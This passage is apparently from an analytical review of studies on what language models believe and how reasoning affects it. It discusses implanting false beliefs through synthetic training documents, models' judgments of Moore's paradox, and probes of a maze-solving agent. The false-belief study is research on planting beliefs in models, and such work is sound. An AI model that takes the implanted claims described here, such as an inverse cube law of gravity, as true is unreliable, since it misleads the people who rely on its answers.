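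Of the experiments described here, these tests come closest to varying a model's aim. A model with a system prompt may be playing a part, like the model in the role of a 17th-century doctor, and may stop when instructed to say what it actually believes. This explanation fits another of their results, that internal representations of claims in the prompt differ from those of genuine knowledge. But the instruction also tells the model that it has learned something false, which is evidence against the claim. A model that changes its answer may therefore have stopped pretending or changed its mind.

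Context mattered too. The model with the false belief about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. An access table would list these as two contradictory rows.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning would undo the false beliefs. They trained a second model, Qwen3-32B, on documents about six of the claims, then asked it about those claims with instructions to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before answering. They conclude that beliefs implanted through documents are robust to the extra reasoning.

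The documents described a whole world in which the claim was true and gave background and supporting arguments, so a model that reasons from what it has learned may return to the claim. More time helps an agent work out the consequences of its beliefs, but those consequences may be false if the beliefs are.

### Sentences that nobody can sensibly assert

When we ask a model what it believes, we assume that an assertion is supposed to express a belief. Philosophers often explain this connection with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it sometimes rains without my knowing. But I can't sensibly assert it, because I would be presenting myself as believing that it is raining and then denying that I do.

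Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognize this. They made three sentences from each of 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed":

- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

The models had to say whether each sentence made sense when someone called Robin sincerely said it. Overall, they accepted the first sentence most often, then Moore's sentence, then the third, which is also how people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentence did not make the models accept it more often.

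The models' judgments also depended on what Robin was doing. If a teacher had asked her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, "but I don't believe that" made sense, because she had not asserted the first part. With reasoning switched on, acceptance of Moore's sentence was 53 percentage points higher in this situation than when Robin asserted it, compared with an increase of 6 points for the ordinary sentence.

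A further test had the models rate how likely Robin was to say Moore's sentence in each of 12 situations and, separately, how likely each situation was given that she had said it. The two sets of ratings should match, but often did not, and the mismatch was greater with reasoning. For example, many models judged that Robin would not say the sentence if she had good evidence that the gate was closed but believed it was open. Yet they still counted this as a situation she could be in, given that she had said it. When they explained why the sentence was odd, many models named Moore's paradox or cited the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not derive it from what a speaker would do.

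Some of the ratings are described as coming from the model's own "speaker", but for these too the model was asked what Robin is likely to say. The experiment therefore tests how models judge another speaker's assertions, not what they assert themselves. It doesn't directly show whether a model asserts what it believes, just as a person's explanation of why lying is wrong doesn't show whether that person lies.

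One could test a model's own assertions by asking it whether 1,022,117 is composite and then whether it believes so. The results would be hard to interpret, because a chatbot may have learned in training to say that it has no beliefs, so it might say that the number is composite and deny believing it. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, we would infer the model's credence from the first answer, and the second would only show what it says about itself.

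### What a model encodes before and after reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a maze on a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before every move, the model received a text version of the whole grid and was told whether it had the key. It then wrote its reasoning and chose to go left, right, up or down. The main comparison covers 3,194 moves.

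They trained probes to detect the model's situation from its internal numbers, once at the last three tokens of the prompt and once at the last three tokens of the reasoning. They also tried to predict its moves. For this, they estimated how much the model values each state of the maze, again from its internal numbers, and assumed that it tends to move to the neighbouring state it values most. For states that they had not used to fit the probes or the values, the results were:

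| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects whether the model has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe detects whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe finds the exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one cell off | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Prediction of the move is correct | 29.2% | 45.2% |

Okcu and colleagues do not establish why the location is harder to pick out after the model reasons. The model may have lost track of where it was while it decided where to go, but a simpler explanation is that the probes use different tokens before and after the reasoning. The prompt contains only the grid and the key status, so the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt are the same whenever it is in the same state. At the end of the reasoning, they also depend on hundreds of tokens of text that differ from one visit to the next, which makes the location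 harder for a probe to pick out.

The model also has less need to represent its location at that point, because the grid is still in the context and available to later tokens. The last reasoning tokens come just before the move, so they may encode mainly what the model is about to do.

The model's answers to direct questions support this explanation. Okcu and colleagues asked it at many points in its reasoning whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Its answers were 82.8% correct before it had settled on a move and 83.0% correct afterwards. If it had lost this information, its accuracy should have fallen.

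The better prediction of moves is also difficult to interpret, because the first figure is for the move the model makes when it has to choose immediately and the second is for the move it makes after reasoning. Without reasoning, the model chose some directions much more often than others, and Okcu and colleagues warn against comparing the two percentages directly. A plausible explanation is that immediate moves partly reflect a habit, such as going right, while moves after reasoning depend more on where they lead.

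The gap in the paper's title is how much expected value the model's move loses compared with the best move, given the probe's estimate of the model's location. In the paper's illustration, going right has an expected value of 2.47 and going up has 3.95, so a model that goes right has a gap of 1.48. The gap averaged 0.47 before reasoning and 0.27 after. This drop may overstate how much more consistent the model became. When a probe spreads its estimate over many cells, the expected values of the four moves tend to be closer together, so even a badly chosen move loses less.

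In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. This resembles the difference between saying and doing that we started with. But each question was separate from the decision and may have led the model to check something it had not considered when it moved, so the mismatch could be a result of context. Three cases are also too few to show how common this is.

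### Stopping the reasoning at different points

The same paper contains the most direct test of what a model can work out with limited reasoning. For each of 1,276 moves, Okcu and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning at up to 80 points and made it choose a direction immediately. The situation and the question stayed the same, so only the amount of reasoning varied.

The model gave the move it would finally make an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. It changed its preferred move about six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through. The median length of the reasoning was 1,480 tokens, and the model typically wrote another 524 after settling. With a threshold of zero tokens, we would often be wrong about which move the model was going to make, but for about half of the moves we could have stopped the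 reasoning at the midpoint without changing the result.

The questions about walls, the key and the door come even closer to Soysal's model, since the model could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". For 46 moves, Okcu and colleagues repeated six such questions at a total of 7,084 points. More reasoning made little difference to accuracy, as expected for facts that the model can find in the grid, but the model needed more reasoning to decide what to do about them. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether one of these answers was correct.

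Longer reasoning also changes the context. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt for one move with reasoning copied from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the copied reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one it had originally made. When the model had given its final move a probability below 0.7, adding one sentence that recommended the second-best move changed its choice every time. The model therefore follows the content of the text, even if the text contains no relevant computation. To separate the effect of content from that of length, one would have to compare reasoning with other text of the same length, as He and colleagues did with filler.

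In the other studies, the amount of computation varied less directly, if at all:

| Study | How the amount of computation varied | What else changed or stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Okcu and colleagues | up to 80 stopping points per move | the text written so far; the model had to answer early |
| Slocum and colleagues | instructions to think for 0 to 30 steps | the instructions; the model may not follow them exactly |
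| Zheng and colleagues | reasoning switched off or on | only two settings, and the questions are about Robin |
| Gekhman and colleagues | one answer or 1,000 | no attempt contained more reasoning |
| Smolin and Wilder | not controlled | the content of each chain of reasoning |

Even the stopping points do not exactly meet Soysal's definition, because they interrupt the model's usual procedure. The 30-step instructions avoid this interruption, but they would be a better test with true conclusions that take many steps to derive than with false claims the model has just learned. The difference between the probe and the answers in *Inside-Out* is especially hard to classify, because Gekhman and colleagues did not let the models reason at length before answering. With a larger budget, a model might have been able to state some of the knowledge they call hidden.
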